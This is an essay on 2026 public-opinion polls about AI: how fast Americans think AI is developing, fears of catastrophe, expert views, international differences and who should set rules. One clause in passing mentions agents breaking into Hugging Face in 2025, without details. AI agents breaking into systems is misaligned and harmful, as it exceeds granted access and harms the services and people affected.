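Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but few want to stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans hold that view. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In the same poll, a slowdown was more popular than a pause, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Egyptian news site El Balad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people preferred slowing AI to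 stopping it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances.

People tend to think AI is better for them than for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports this difference in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, and Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar one in a Pew survey. For example, a person who enjoys using a chatbot can still worry about its effect on other people's jobs.

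The surge of news about dangerous AI in 2026 seems to have changed opinions less than one might expect. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that about the same share of voters thought AI could get out of control as in August 2025, before agents broke into Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since.

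These are the main American results from 2026:

| Poll | People surveyed | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast; about a quarter about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Americans; number not given | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | 30% pause to assess safety; 47% slow down to do so; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up |
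| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited; 37% equally; 9% more excited |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Adults; number not given | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% good; 57% bad |
| The same | The same | Is AI good or bad for you personally? | 50% good; 49% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 5 October | Registered voters; number not given | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% agreed |

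In the ABC News poll (questions shortened here), 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

Older Americans are somewhat less hostile to AI than younger ones, as Bostrom's argument would predict. In the ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. But this is weak support for his argument, because young people may instead be worried about finding work. Pew Research Center also found that about half or more of every age group it surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI.

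Attitudes to AI differ greatly between countries. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern was lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, compared with about half of people in the United States, Brazil and Australia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, so its samples in China and Indonesia were probably richer and more urban than the population. Neither survey asked about catastrophe, and both took place before the incidents of 2026. They still suggest that American voters would poorly represent the views of people in Asia.

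### Do experts see it differently?

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does. In Pew research published in 2025, 56% of experts viewed AI's effects positively, compared with 17% of Americans, according to Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many also earn their living from it.

AI experts are not clearly less worried about catastrophe than the public. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10%, and more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Experts and the public therefore disagree more about the benefits than about whether to slow down.

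### How much should public opinion count?

A government cannot learn from a poll how likely AI is to cause extinction. Large groups sometimes make good estimates because their errors cancel out, but this works only if people err independently, and many people got their ideas about AI from the same news and films. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that a truck driver in Minnesota mentioned "Terminator" when asked about AI's dangers. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, a subject he knows much more about.

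Poll answers also depend on the choices people are given. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* found that 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was safety standards, but 63% preferred a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation.

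Strong opinions in a poll may not decide how people vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Yet in November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that restricted data centres, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Those votes are poor evidence that people fear a catastrophe, because opponents of data centres mentioned the environment more often than distrust of AI.

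Public opinion deserves much more weight on how much danger is acceptable and who should receive the benefits. Engineers may know better than voters whether a launch has a 1% or a 5% risk of killing everyone, but their training does not entitle them to decide that either risk is worth taking. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation, although 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. A government could reasonably conclude from these answers that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for more safety, though not exactly how much risk they would tolerate.

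Americans are less sure who should set the rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey that allowed more than one answer, 54% wanted the government to set them, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and only 16% would let each company write its own. A larger share, 72%, wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither political party to handle AI well, but 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

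These answers fit a system like the one for industrial plants, in which independent experts estimate the danger and elected governments decide how much to allow. Companies would supply evidence but not approve their own launches. When a danger crosses borders, governments would also have to negotiate the limit with other countries, including those whose people have more to gain from AI than Americans do.
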